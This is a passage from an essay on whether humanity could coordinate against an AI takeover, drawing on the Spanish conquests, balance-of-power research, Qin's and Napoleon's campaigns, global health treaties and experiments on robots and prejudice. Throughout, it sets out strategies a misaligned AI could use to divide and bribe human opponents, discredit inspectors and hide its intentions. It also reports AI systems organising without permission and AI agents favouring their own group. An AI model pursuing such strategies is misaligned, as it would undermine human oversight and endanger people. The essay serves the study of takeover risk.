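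Not all of these cases count against Kokotajlo, because he claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible. An AI could also cooperate with strong opponents while attacking weak ones, as the Europeans did. But these cases do mean we can't use Cortés and Pizarro to estimate how often a small force would succeed. Kokotajlo has criticised Carlsmith for giving a misaligned AI only a 40 percent chance of taking over even after it had escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. The conquests are a reason not to put that chance near zero, but we can't use them to determine whether 40 percent is too low.

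Divided peoples sometimes held out as well. The Maya of Yucatán lived under many small dynasties. According to Restall, the Spaniards tried to exploit these dynasties' rivalries, as they had elsewhere, but had to settle for unreliable alliances. No ally controlled more than a small part of the peninsula, and the Spaniards never gained control of all of it. By contrast, Pizarro could give orders to much of Peru by capturing its ruler. Being united under one ruler is a weakness if an enemy can capture or deceive that ruler, which supports Buterin's case for local defences against AI.

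Seeley's examples of failed conquest are the Dutch, whom Spain couldn't subdue in eighty years, and the three million American colonists, who defeated Britain while the East India Company was winning in India. The Dutch and the Americans also had separate provinces with their own interests. The difference, he thought, was that an intelligent people with a strong sense of belonging together is nearly impossible to conquer. Such a people doesn't need to agree about everything to resist, as long as the invader can't hire enough of them to fight the rest.

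### What an AI would need from people

An AI system would need help for different reasons than the conquerors did. Cortés had too few Spanish soldiers, so most of his army had to be local. An AI could copy itself wherever it had enough computers, but it would need electricity, replacement parts and buildings to run in, all of which people currently provide. Spaniards who lost their allies could still look for food, whereas an AI that lost its power supply would stop at once unless it had copies elsewhere.

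This dependence gives people an advantage that the Aztecs didn't have. Kokotajlo himself expects an AI to start in a laboratory with few resources. Its developers own the machines it runs on and can test it many times before they trust it, while the Inca emperor had one meeting with Pizarro and misjudged him. People can also learn from Tlaxcala's history before accepting an offer from an AI, although the AI can learn from it too.

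But an AI would need help from only enough of the people who run power stations and data centres in one place. They might work for ordinary wages, perhaps without knowing who they were working for. The East India Company conquered India in much the same way, with soldiers who fought for pay. A government that needed the AI against a rival might also give it the kind of protected base that Karnofsky described.

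An AI's dependence on human allies might not last. The British still needed Indian soldiers a century after Buxar, and the Spaniards had new wars for the Tlaxcalans to fight, which probably helped Tlaxcala keep its privileges. If an AI could eventually use robots to build and repair everything it needed, its human allies would have less to bargain with than Tlaxcala did.

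## The historical record of uniting against a common danger

Tlaxcala's rulers feared the Aztecs more than the Spaniards, so they allied with the Spaniards. In other conflicts, old enemies have united against a power that threatened them all. The record of how often they did so, and what it required, gives some indication of whether governments would unite against AI systems.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and waiting

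Political scientists disagree about what states do when one of them becomes much stronger than the rest. Kenneth Waltz's 1979 theory predicts that the others will balance against it, by forming an alliance or building up their own forces. They don't have to like each other to do this, because each wants to survive and a state that has conquered one neighbour may want another. Stephen Walt later argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state is depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. On Walt's account, a very powerful AI system might provoke little resistance as long as it seemed friendly.

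The rival prediction is that states bandwagon, meaning they join the stronger side. Scholars used to treat this as giving in to a threat, but *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) argues that states usually do it for gain. States balance to keep what they have, but they can join the stronger side to get something they want, even if they don't fear it. Schweller also describes Steven David's finding that leaders in poor countries sometimes align with a hostile foreign power because enemies at home are more likely to overthrow them. A president who feared a coup might accept an AI system's help for the same reason.

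States can also leave the fighting to others, which political scientists call buck-passing. This is the problem of Hume's meadow again, because stopping a conqueror protects even the states that didn't help.

The response to Hitler shows how hard it is to tell which theory is right. One of Walt's critics complained that the democracies took years to balance against Hitler despite ample warning. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Even if Walt is right, that vigorous response began less than six months before the war.

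### The evidence from outside Europe

The theory of balancing grew out of modern European history, in which no state conquered the whole continent for long. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested the theory on other parts of the world and found no general tendency towards balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the case studies at greater length. They cover Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

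The researchers counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to stop a power that might dominate the whole system. It could find allies or strengthen itself, for example by copying the leader's weapons or administration. A state that joined the leading power to defeat a local rival was bandwagoning. The researchers assessed outcomes separately from behaviour, because states might try to balance and still lose. In their cases one state came to dominate "over and over again". According to an anonymous reader's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), its overall estimate is that states balanced about half of the time.

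Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails:

- States far from the danger leave the work to those nearby, and those nearby may submit because they would rather have a mild overlord than be destroyed.
- Rulers often can't tell which of several ambitious states is the one to worry about.
- Copying a rival's reforms is expensive and threatens powerful people at home, who resist it.
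- An expanding state can bribe some of its opponents to stay out, or set factions within a country against each other.
- If a conqueror is good at governing, each conquest gives it more soldiers and taxes for the next one.

Balancing against one power can help another to rise. By the researchers' definition, Tlaxcala was arguably balancing when it joined Cortés against the Aztecs, so a government can make this mistake while following the theory.

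New powers from Europe's edges, such as Russia and later the United States, repeatedly joined in and restored the balance of power. Humanity as a whole would lack this advantage against AI systems, because people could look for outside help only from other AI systems.

Even European states balanced against only some kinds of power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied the last five centuries and found that alliances against the leading power were common on the European continent but much rarer against the leading sea power. States allied with the sea power more often than against it, and when it grew stronger, fewer and smaller alliances opposed it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. An AI system that made its partners rich and took no territory might resemble a sea power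 more than a conqueror like Napoleon.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. States may still sometimes balance against a stronger power, and an AI takeover might provoke more balancing than ancient conquests did. Many rulers who submitted to Assyria or Rome could expect to live, and perhaps to keep their palaces. Governments that believed an AI system would kill everyone would have no such reason to submit. But they would have to believe this in time to act, and the system would have a strong reason to persuade them otherwise.

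### How Qin conquered six rivals

Ancient China is the most worrying case because its states did balance successfully for more than three centuries. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* begins this history in 656 BCE, when an alliance stopped the southern state of Chu from expanding. Several other states later tried to dominate the region, and their neighbours or their own exhaustion stopped each of them. Then Qin, a state on the western edge that had recently lost land to a neighbour, conquered all the others.

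From 356 BCE, Qin's rulers reorganised the country for war. They gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything the owners didn't need to live on, and introduced universal conscription. Soldiers could earn land and honours for victories and faced torture or death for deserting. The rulers said they only wanted Qin to regain its place among the great powers, which was fairly believable because it had been weak for so long.

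Before the reforms, Qin had started 7 percent of the wars involving great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, or 54 percent, and won 47 of the 51. The weaker states could respond with *hezong*, an alliance against the strongest state, but a diplomat told Qin's king that this was impractical, since "even blood brothers fight over money". They formed only eight such alliances in response to Qin's 51 attacks. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat Qin, but not decisively. Qin's six rivals also fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

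Qin also worked hard to keep its rivals from uniting, and the table lists some of its methods. A *li* is about half a kilometre. Historians disagree about whether the figures for 312 BCE refer to length or area.

| Year BCE | Obstacle | What Qin did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Wei, a stronger neighbour | Invited Wei's commander to peace talks and captured him | Qin took territory with little fighting |
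| 312 | An alliance between Chu and Qi, the two strongest states | Promised Chu 600 *li* of land to leave, then gave it 6 | Chu attacked Qin in anger while Qi looked on, and lost 600 *li* and two cities |
| 279 | Zhao, which could attack Qin from behind during an invasion of Chu | Asked Zhao for a peace agreement | Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory |
| 260 | Zhao's army, which had held out for two years | Bribed Zhao's officials to have the commander dismissed | Zhao suffered a crushing defeat |
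| 247 | An alliance under a single commander, which had just defeated Qin | Bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne | Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart |

Greed explains some of this, but Qin's rivals also had trouble seeing where the main danger was. Until 288 BCE, Qi was stronger than Qin, and Qin encouraged the others to fight Qi. It became obvious that Qin was the greatest threat only after an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BCE, and by then most of the states that might have stopped Qin were badly weakened. Governments busy watching each other's armies could similarly overlook an AI system that is still weaker than any of them.

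By 257 BCE, Qin held about half of the territory, and balancing against it had become dangerous. The philosopher Han Fei complained that states lost their land bit by bit if they gave in to Qin and wore out their armies if they rescued their neighbours. In the final wars, the remaining states called up men, women and teenagers, so they were willing to resist. But Qin attacked quickly and paid more bribes to prevent a last alliance. The states fought alone, and Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE.

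Hui doesn't think this outcome was inevitable. The alliance of 247 BCE drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River even though Qin was already large. It was the only alliance against Qin with a unified command, which suggests that organisation mattered as well as numbers, and may explain why Qin took such trouble to remove its commander.

### What it took to defeat Napoleon

Napoleon nearly did in Europe what Qin had done in China. Five coalitions against France, beginning in 1792, collapsed before the sixth defeated him in 1814. Several members of the sixth coalition had earlier made peace with him or fought on his side, and the Austrian emperor had given him a daughter in marriage in 1810.

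Hui argues that Napoleon's great weakness was his need for allies. Half of the 600,000 soldiers he led into Russia in 1812 came from other countries. Qin had invaded Chu with an army of the same size, raised entirely from its own people. Qin could therefore slaughter defeated armies so that its enemies wouldn't recover, but Napoleon had to leave Prussia and Austria strong enough to be useful. After his army was destroyed in Russia, first Prussia and then Austria turned those forces against him. Britain had a better system of public borrowing than France, and used its money to draw his allies away.

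The allies had also learned from their earlier defeats. In 1813 they agreed that any army facing Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals, and they beat him at Leipzig in October. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia each promised in the Treaty of Chaumont of March 1814 to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also promised the other three £5 million. The treaty addressed the two easiest ways to break up a coalition: offering one member a private deal and waiting until another runs out of money.

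The coalition against Napoleon split after defeating him in 1814. Its members disagreed about who should get Poland and Saxony, and in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia. When Napoleon escaped from Elba a few weeks later, the four powers joined forces again.

Some historians think that Napoleon defeated himself by trying to conquer too much. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutral states and even allies, so success depends on attacking them in the right order. Hitler made a similar error, which helped the Allies in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had divided Poland with Germany in 1939, and it joined the fight against Hitler only because he invaded it in 1941. We can't rely on an AI system to make the same mistake of attacking its partners too early.

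### Smallpox, the ozone layer and COVID-19

People have sometimes cooperated much better against non-military dangers. In 1958, at the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. When the WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was still infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the programme. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated. The campaign cost about $300 million.

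Smallpox was unusually easy to fight. It had no animal hosts, and nearly everyone who could spread it had a visible rash. One dose of a cheap vaccine gave years of protection. Health workers could find each patient and vaccinate the people around them, so they didn't have to persuade the whole world to get vaccinated. Every country had to take part, since one remaining outbreak could spread the disease again, but each had its own reason to do so. Rich countries that were already free of smallpox could stop paying to vaccinate their own people.

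The Soviet government had proposed eradicating smallpox. Yet Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later reported that his country went on developing the disease as a weapon to use against other people, even after it had been eradicated.

The ozone treaty addressed a harder problem, because companies were making money from the chemicals that caused it. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. The UN Environment Programme reports that countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone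 layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to cooperate. Members restricted trade in CFCs with nonmembers, so a country could not take over the market by staying out. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. Outsiders could also detect cheating. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

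COVID-19 left less time to respond, and scientists cooperated remarkably well, but governments cooperated much less over supplies. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies in several countries had working vaccines before the end of the year. But by late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories restricting exports of masks, medicines or other goods because of the pandemic. Rich countries also bought most of the early vaccine supply for themselves. COVAX, a programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones.

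Everybody had an interest in ending the Covid-19 pandemic, but a vaccine dose that went to one country couldn't also go to another, and politicians answered to their own voters. People without symptoms could spread the virus, so it was hard to tell who was infectious. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, and postponed the details of how to share samples and vaccines. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organisation, did not take part.

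### When the danger can make offers

Qin offered rewards for letting it in whenever an alliance against it was close to working. A virus can spread because people are selfish, but it can't offer them rewards, which is a serious reason not to treat smallpox as a precedent for resisting an AI takeover. If smallpox had been able to promise one government immunity in exchange for expelling Henderson's vaccinators, the campaign would have needed a way to punish that government or make it a better offer.

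An intelligent opponent can also choose which part of the defence to attack. The virus that causes COVID-19 evolved to evade some people's immunity, but it could not identify the official a vaccination campaign depended on and spread a rumour about him. Qin did much the same to the commander of the coalition against it in 247 BCE. An AI system might try to discredit the head of an inspection agency, or give each government different evidence about who was to blame.

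The danger from AI is also harder to detect than smallpox or CFCs were. Smallpox patients had rashes, and CFCs stayed in the air, where anyone with the right instruments could measure them. Some of what an AI system needs, such as electricity and large numbers of chips, is hard to conceal, but its intentions are much easier to conceal, especially if people rely on other AI systems to check them.

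Unlike a virus, an opponent that makes offers has partners who can betray it. Britain paid Napoleon's allies to leave him, and their departure was disastrous because he depended on them. People could likewise try to outbid an AI system for the help of its human allies, but this could work only while the system needed them.

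## Experiments on people: does a non-human rival unite them?

A non-human rival might make people feel that they belong together. An alliance doesn't require that feeling, since the governments that defeated Napoleon didn't have to like each other, but it may make an alliance easier to form and harder to break up with bribes. Psychologists have tested whether robots unite people in this way and, more recently, have begun experiments with chatbots.

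### The common in-group theory

People favour their own group even when the group means almost nothing to them. In experiments since the early 1970s, researchers have divided strangers into groups by tossing coins, and the strangers still gave more money to members of their own group. Psychologists call the people someone treats as "us" the in-group and those they treat as "them" the out-group.

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and others developed the common in-group theory, which holds that prejudice falls when members of two groups start to think of themselves as one larger group. For example, roommates from different ethnic groups were more likely to become friends if they thought of themselves as sharing a human identity. The largest such group is the whole species, and panhumanism is the feeling of belonging with all other humans.

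Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, predicted that thinking about robots would increase panhumanism. Christians and Muslims have different beliefs, but comparing them with a robot makes it more noticeable that both are flesh and blood. On this account, the contrast is enough to increase panhumanism, even if the robots don't attack anyone.

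### Six studies of robots and prejudice

Jackson and his colleagues tested the prediction in six studies with 3,312 participants. In one, some people read an article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs. Others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which described rising automation as largely a myth. The researchers analysed the answers of the 323 people who passed a check on what they had read. Those who had read about the rise of robots were less anxious about out-groups. They also rejected fewer groups as neighbours, an average of 0.38 out of four, compared with 0.59 among the other readers. Both differences only just met the usual standard of statistical significance, and a third, in hostility to immigrants, fell short of it.

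The effects were close to d = 0.2, meaning the two groups' averages differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If we picked one reader of each article at random, the one who had read about the rise of robots would be the less prejudiced in about 56 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if the articles had no effect. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no true control group, because nobody read an article about something else. The article about the rise of robots may have made its readers more tolerant, or the reassuring article may have made its readers less so.

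In another experiment, researchers asked 729 people to imagine being the treasurer of a future community, with $3,000 to share out as bonuses. They saw photographs of its members one at a time, with their jobs, and gave each between $0 and $200. Black workers got an average of $4.67 less than White workers when the community was all human, and $1.29 less when some of its members were robots. The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

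This experiment comes closer to measuring behavior than a questionnaire does, but the community and the money were imaginary. The instructions described the robots as living and working beside people with roughly equal status, not as rivals, so the experiment can't show how people would treat each other if the robots were trying to take over.

The other four studies used different methods:

| Study | People analysed | Method | Result |
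|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Measured people's anxiety about robots and their prejudice against other people | People who were more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25 |
| 3 | 599 | Asked everyone to rate human out-groups as in-laws, managers, doctors, politicians and military commanders, and asked half to rate a humanoid robot too | Those who also rated a robot gave the human groups about 8 points more out of 100 |
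| 5 | 583 | Asked people to write about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt anxious, or their breakfast | Those who wrote about robots classed about one more group, out of twelve, with themselves, but they were no less prejudiced |
| 6 | 607 | Told half the participants that robots might soon marry people, take jobs and run for office | They felt closer to humanity and rated out-groups about 5 points higher out of 100 |

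Some of these results have simpler explanations than panhumanism. Someone who has just imagined a robot as a son-in-law may find a human of another religion more acceptable by comparison, without feeling any closer to humanity. In the sixth study, participants who read about robots were also asked to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which strongly hinted at what the researchers expected.

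In the fifth study, writing about robots didn't reduce prejudice overall, contrary to the theory. It did make people class more groups with themselves, and those who did so were less prejudiced on average. Jackson and his colleagues suspect that chance or their absorbing new box-sorting task hid the effect. Their combined studies showed an average effect of d = 0.26 in the predicted direction. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication.

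### Worry about automation and hostility to immigrants

A larger set of studies from the same year pointed the other way. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, report twelve studies with 31,581 participants. Seven used American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, this held after the researchers allowed for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as companies moving jobs overseas.

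Gamez-Djokic and Waytz explain the link through two kinds of threat. A realistic threat threatens people's jobs, money or safety, and a symbolic one threatens their values and identity. People who worried about automation tended to see immigrants as both.

In their last experiment, participants decided what percentage of each kind of worker a company should lay off. In one version the company was restructuring and shrinking some departments, and in the other it was adopting technology that would do many of its workers' tasks. Participants laid off a greater percentage of immigrants when the reason was automation. The company was imaginary, like the community in the wage experiment, but here a non-human competitor made people treat an out-group worse.

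Other experiments have found little effect in either direction. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, showed 2,977 Americans an article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. Some versions gave no reason, and others said machines would do part of the work. On average, learning that machines were the cause didn't change people's views on immigration, tariffs, taxes on firms or help for the unemployed. Ladreit also describes a 2019 experiment in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. Their beliefs about the threat to American jobs became more accurate, but their views on immigration, trade and redistribution stayed the same.

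Ladreit's participants became more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own, and they didn't think automation was especially unfair. People who think a danger will mostly affect others have little reason to change whom they count as allies, and many may think this about an AI takeover until it is well under way.

### Why the results conflict

Jackson and colleagues knew of evidence against their theory and had found some themselves. In data from 37 countries, the countries that automated fastest over 42 years also became more prejudiced, partly because unemployment rose. They explain this by suggesting that automation brings humans together when people picture robots as a distinct group, such as humanoid workers in a factory. But when people think of self-checkout counters and disappearing jobs, the only rivals they can see are other people who want the same work.

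They add that workers may blame foreigners when they don't know that machines took their jobs. Ladreit found some support for this. Among people who said they had lost work to robots or foreign competition, those who read about unexplained layoffs were more likely than others to favour nationalist policies, but this difference disappeared among those who read that machines were responsible.

The explanation doesn't fit all the results, though. The article "Robots: Here to Stay?" was about lost jobs, yet it seemed to make readers more tolerant. Participants in the layoff experiment knew that technology was the cause of the layoffs, but still chose to dismiss more immigrants.

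What people had to share out may also matter. The imaginary treasurers were handing out bonuses, while participants in the layoff task had to decide who would suffer. Research on other dangers suggests that this difference is important. *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, by Miao, Liu and colleagues, reports experiments about pandemics and earthquakes in which a common threat made groups more willing to cooperate when resources didn't seem scarce. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, also by Miao, Liu and colleagues, reports three further studies with 840 participants. People cooperated more across groups when the researchers described a crisis as a threat to safety, and less when they described it as a threat to resources.

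AI can be described as a question of safety, as in warnings that AI systems might kill everyone, or of resources, as in arguments about which country will get the new data centres or whose workers will lose their jobs. An AI system that wanted to keep people divided would therefore do better to get them arguing about who should receive its help than about whether it was dangerous.

Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, argue that the threat from robots usually divides people. In eight studies using existing data, questionnaires and experiments, they found that people who felt threatened by robots were less willing to help others, mainly those in out-groups. Participants worried about the future of humanity as a whole, but the worry made them less generous. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because robots seem to take scarce jobs, and because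 they threaten some people much more than others, so people don't feel they are all suffering together.

People can also blame other people for AI in a way they can't for an earthquake. *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Gray, Yam, Waytz and others, points out that humans design machines, often to replace other humans. A chapter on COVID-19 at Social Science Space describes research in which threats from outside a group tended to increase solidarity and threats from within tended to undermine it. Someone who thinks of a rogue AI system as a new species might see it as an outside threat, while someone who thinks of it as the product of an irresponsible company might see it as a threat from within.

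A robot that seems more human might not bring people together either. In an experiment described by PsyPost, 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance, which seemed to express feeling, were more willing to accept poor treatment of human employees, such as replacing their hot meals with meal-replacement shakes. The researchers' *Methodological Details Appendix* reports the same result in another study, which made the robot seem emotional in a different way. Jackson and colleagues expected the contrast with robots to make people value each other more, but here a robot that narrowed the contrast seemed to make people value human workers less.

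### Humankind or country?

Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, asked whether people who know more about AI feel closer to other humans. They measured how strongly Chinese adults identified with all humans and with Chinese people, and subtracted the second score from the first. In a June 2020 survey of 806 people, this gap had a correlation of 0.30 with hands-on AI experience that required some understanding of how AI worked. Such experience could therefore account for about 9 percent of the variation in the gap. Frequent use of AI products alone made no clear difference.

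Wang and Peng think that people who understand AI are more likely to see it as a separate group comparable to humans. They repeated the survey about six months later with 886 people and found no clear link beyond the one explained by how human-like AI seemed and how soon people expected it to match human abilities. In a third survey, of 981 people, they still found a link after controlling for education, travel abroad and fear of losing jobs to AI. The correlation was stronger among 87 Americans (0.71) than among 90 Chinese participants (0.36), but the Americans were about thirteen years older on average.

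None of this shows that learning about AI makes people feel closer to humanity. Curiosity about the wider world might lead someone both to try new technology and to care about foreigners. Wang and Peng did these surveys before ChatGPT came out, when using AI rarely meant having a long conversation with it, so the pattern may be different now.

The surveys also show that a feeling for humanity has to compete with national identity. On a scale from 9 to 45, the average participant in the first survey scored about 13 points lower for identification with humankind than for identification with Chinese people. Wang and Peng separately compared people they had surveyed in January 2020, before most of China was aware of COVID-19, with others they surveyed that June. National identification was 3.5 points higher in the June group, while identification with humankind showed no clear change. Although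 the virus threatened everyone, it seems to have strengthened people's identification with their country rather than with humankind.

Other research on shared dangers has similar results. *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) reports three studies with 955 participants, in which dangers to all of humanity made people more attached to their own country. Shanaah (2024) reviews earlier experiments and notes that merely reminding Europeans and North Americans of climate change increased ethnocentrism and racism. *Public Preferences for Intergroup Assistance in Conflicts Facing Joint External Threats* (2024) found that people in Israel who felt more threatened by COVID-19 were hardly any more willing to cooperate with the out-group in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and that their political ideology mattered much more.

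Patriotism may lead people to fight hard against an AI system that threatens their country, but it could also make them less willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) concludes that a common threat can either help or hinder cooperation, depending on the groups' existing relations. If so, we can't use experiments on strangers with no history of conflict to infer how rival governments would respond to AI.

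### When the robots are teammates

In the experiments so far, any robots were separate from the human groups. In *Our Robots, Our Team* (2020), the psychologist Marlena Fraune put people and robots on the same team, as in the mixed coalitions described earlier. She had 81 students play a price-guessing game in which two teams competed, each made up of two humans and two robots. After each round, a member of the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. Fraune told the students that the robots could hear much as people do and would find the noise about as unpleasant. But she had rigged the game, and nobody heard the loudest blasts.

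Students gave their robot teammates softer blasts of noise than their human opponents, although they knew the opponents were people and had met them just before the game. They treated humans better than robots on the whole, and gave the softest blasts to their human teammates. But a player's team affected the volume much more than whether the player was human. This was true even when the robots were disc-shaped machines that only beeped. Fraune had found the same pattern in earlier studies with other robots.

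The students liked their robot teammates about as much as their human opponents, giving the robots an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale and the opponents almost the same. People may therefore side with machines against other people without liking the machines more, so asking people how they feel about AI could be a poor way to predict whom they would help.

The game also pushed students towards harming somebody. They could give each noise level to only one player, so at least one player had to get 115 decibels or more, and the team colours suggested which one. The students were about nineteen on average and had known their robots for only minutes. In a real conflict they might hesitate to hurt a person to benefit a machine, or be much more loyal to an AI system they had relied on for years.

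de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams*, found an even weaker preference for humans. Their participants played a reaction-time game with a human or robot partner against a similar pair, and rated how good or bad each player's result made them feel. They were happier when teammates won and took more pleasure in opponents' losses. It made little difference whether the player was a person, a humanoid robot or a small machine-like one, but people who identified more with their team showed more favouritism.

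These results are compatible with the panhumanism studies. People may feel closer to other humans when they think of humans on one side and robots on the other, but team loyalty can easily outweigh shared humanity when each side contains both. So an AI system seeking human help would do better to present itself as a member of somebody's team than as a representative of AI. For the same reason, a government could probably get its soldiers to defend the country's AI systems against foreigners.

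### Experiments with chatbots

Most of these studies used robots or articles about automation, which are poor substitutes for the AI systems people use now. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026), registered in January 2026, describes a planned experiment that would use AI models instead. In it, 600 people would divide paid tasks between two workers. One would always be a human from the participant's own group, such as a fellow Democrat. The other would be a human or an AI model, from either the same group or the opposing one. The researchers would classify each model as Democratic or Republican by the political leaning an earlier study found in it. They would also vary how much each worker earns the participant, to measure how much money people will give up to favour their own group.

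The registration describes the design but contains no results. One of the two workers is always an in-group human, so participants never choose directly between an AI from their own group and a human from the opposing one. That choice would be the closest equivalent of Fraune's choice between robot teammates and human opponents.

Two other experiments used AI as a go-between. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had 658 White Americans hold a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants. The model encouraged them to think of themselves and immigrants as one group, as separate groups, or as different groups within a larger one. The conversations could weaken the boundary between "us" and "them", but people's behaviour didn't change accordingly. Dovidio helped develop the common in-group theory, so one of its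 supporters is reporting this gap between how people classify others and how they treat them.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had American partisans talk to an AI system that stood in for a supporter of the other party. To measure how much people wanted to avoid such conversations, the researchers offered them the alternative of reflecting on their own death. Partisans were more willing to talk to the AI than to a human opponent, and talking to it reduced their hostility to the other party.

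Here people come together because of what the AI says, rather than because of the contrast with something non-human. The result is therefore less reassuring for a conflict with AI, since a system that can calm a quarrel between two groups might also be able to make one worse.

### From small effects to a real conflict

The effects on attitudes could matter even though they are small. Living through an attack by AI systems might change people's feelings much more than reading a short article does. In the earlier example with three factions, even a small change could have led a faction to keep resisting if it was already nearly certain enough of the others. But this would depend on what each faction's leaders believed, and we can learn little about that from the average opinion of online volunteers.

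The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If a weak reminder of robots makes people slightly more tolerant in one experiment and slightly less generous in another, we can't predict the effect of a strong threat by scaling up the first result. Even a real increase in panhumanism might not last. Zhu, Li and colleagues note in *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* that some studies have found the benefits of a common identity to be short-lived.

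Most of the experiments measured prejudice, which is only loosely connected to how well people can coordinate. People can be happy to have foreign neighbours without being willing to risk their lives for them, and governments can fight alongside allies they despise. An experiment closer to a takeover would give two rival groups real money to lose, let them pool it against an AI system, and then have the system secretly offer one group a larger share for changing sides. Without such an offer, researchers can find out whether a non-human rival makes people feel closer, but not whether they would still feel that way if one group were offered a bribe.

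## Experiments and field observation: do AI systems act as one side?

AI systems would probably find it easier to unite if they thought of themselves as "us" and of people as "them". But they learn from human writing, in which "us" usually means a country, a party or a team. Researchers have begun to test whom AI systems favour. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI systems organised themselves without permission, which let investigators study how they cooperate outside an experiment.

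### Copies that favoured their own group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a version of the coin-toss experiments on AI agents, which are AI systems that make decisions and act on them over many steps. They created 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and randomly divided them into two groups. In each round, an agent divided points between two others and got none itself.

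The agent did this by choosing one of 13 columns in a table with two rows. The top number went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other. In one version, the middle column gave each recipient 12 points. Each step to the left moved a point from the bottom recipient to the top one, so column 1 gave them 18 and 6. In two other versions, the bottom recipient lost either two points or half a point for each point the top one gained.

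When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to column 7, the middle column. When only the top recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the average was well to the left. But it stayed near the middle if the researchers had told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

| Cost to the other group of each point gained | Average column when the other group were AI agents | Average column when the researchers called the other group human |
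|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

One agent treated two members of its own group equally, and also treated two members of the other group equally. When it had to choose between the groups, it gave 19 points to the member of its own group and took 14 from the member of the other, explaining, "I want to support my own group member the most". The bias against other agents also grew over repeated rounds.

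Wang and colleagues think the models picked up the bias from human writing, and that a separate norm about treating people well holds it back. Agents that doubted the others were really human could go back to favouring their own group. This is a serious weakness, because a system that deals with people only through a website may be unable to tell whether they are human, and one that thinks it is being tested may assume they aren't.

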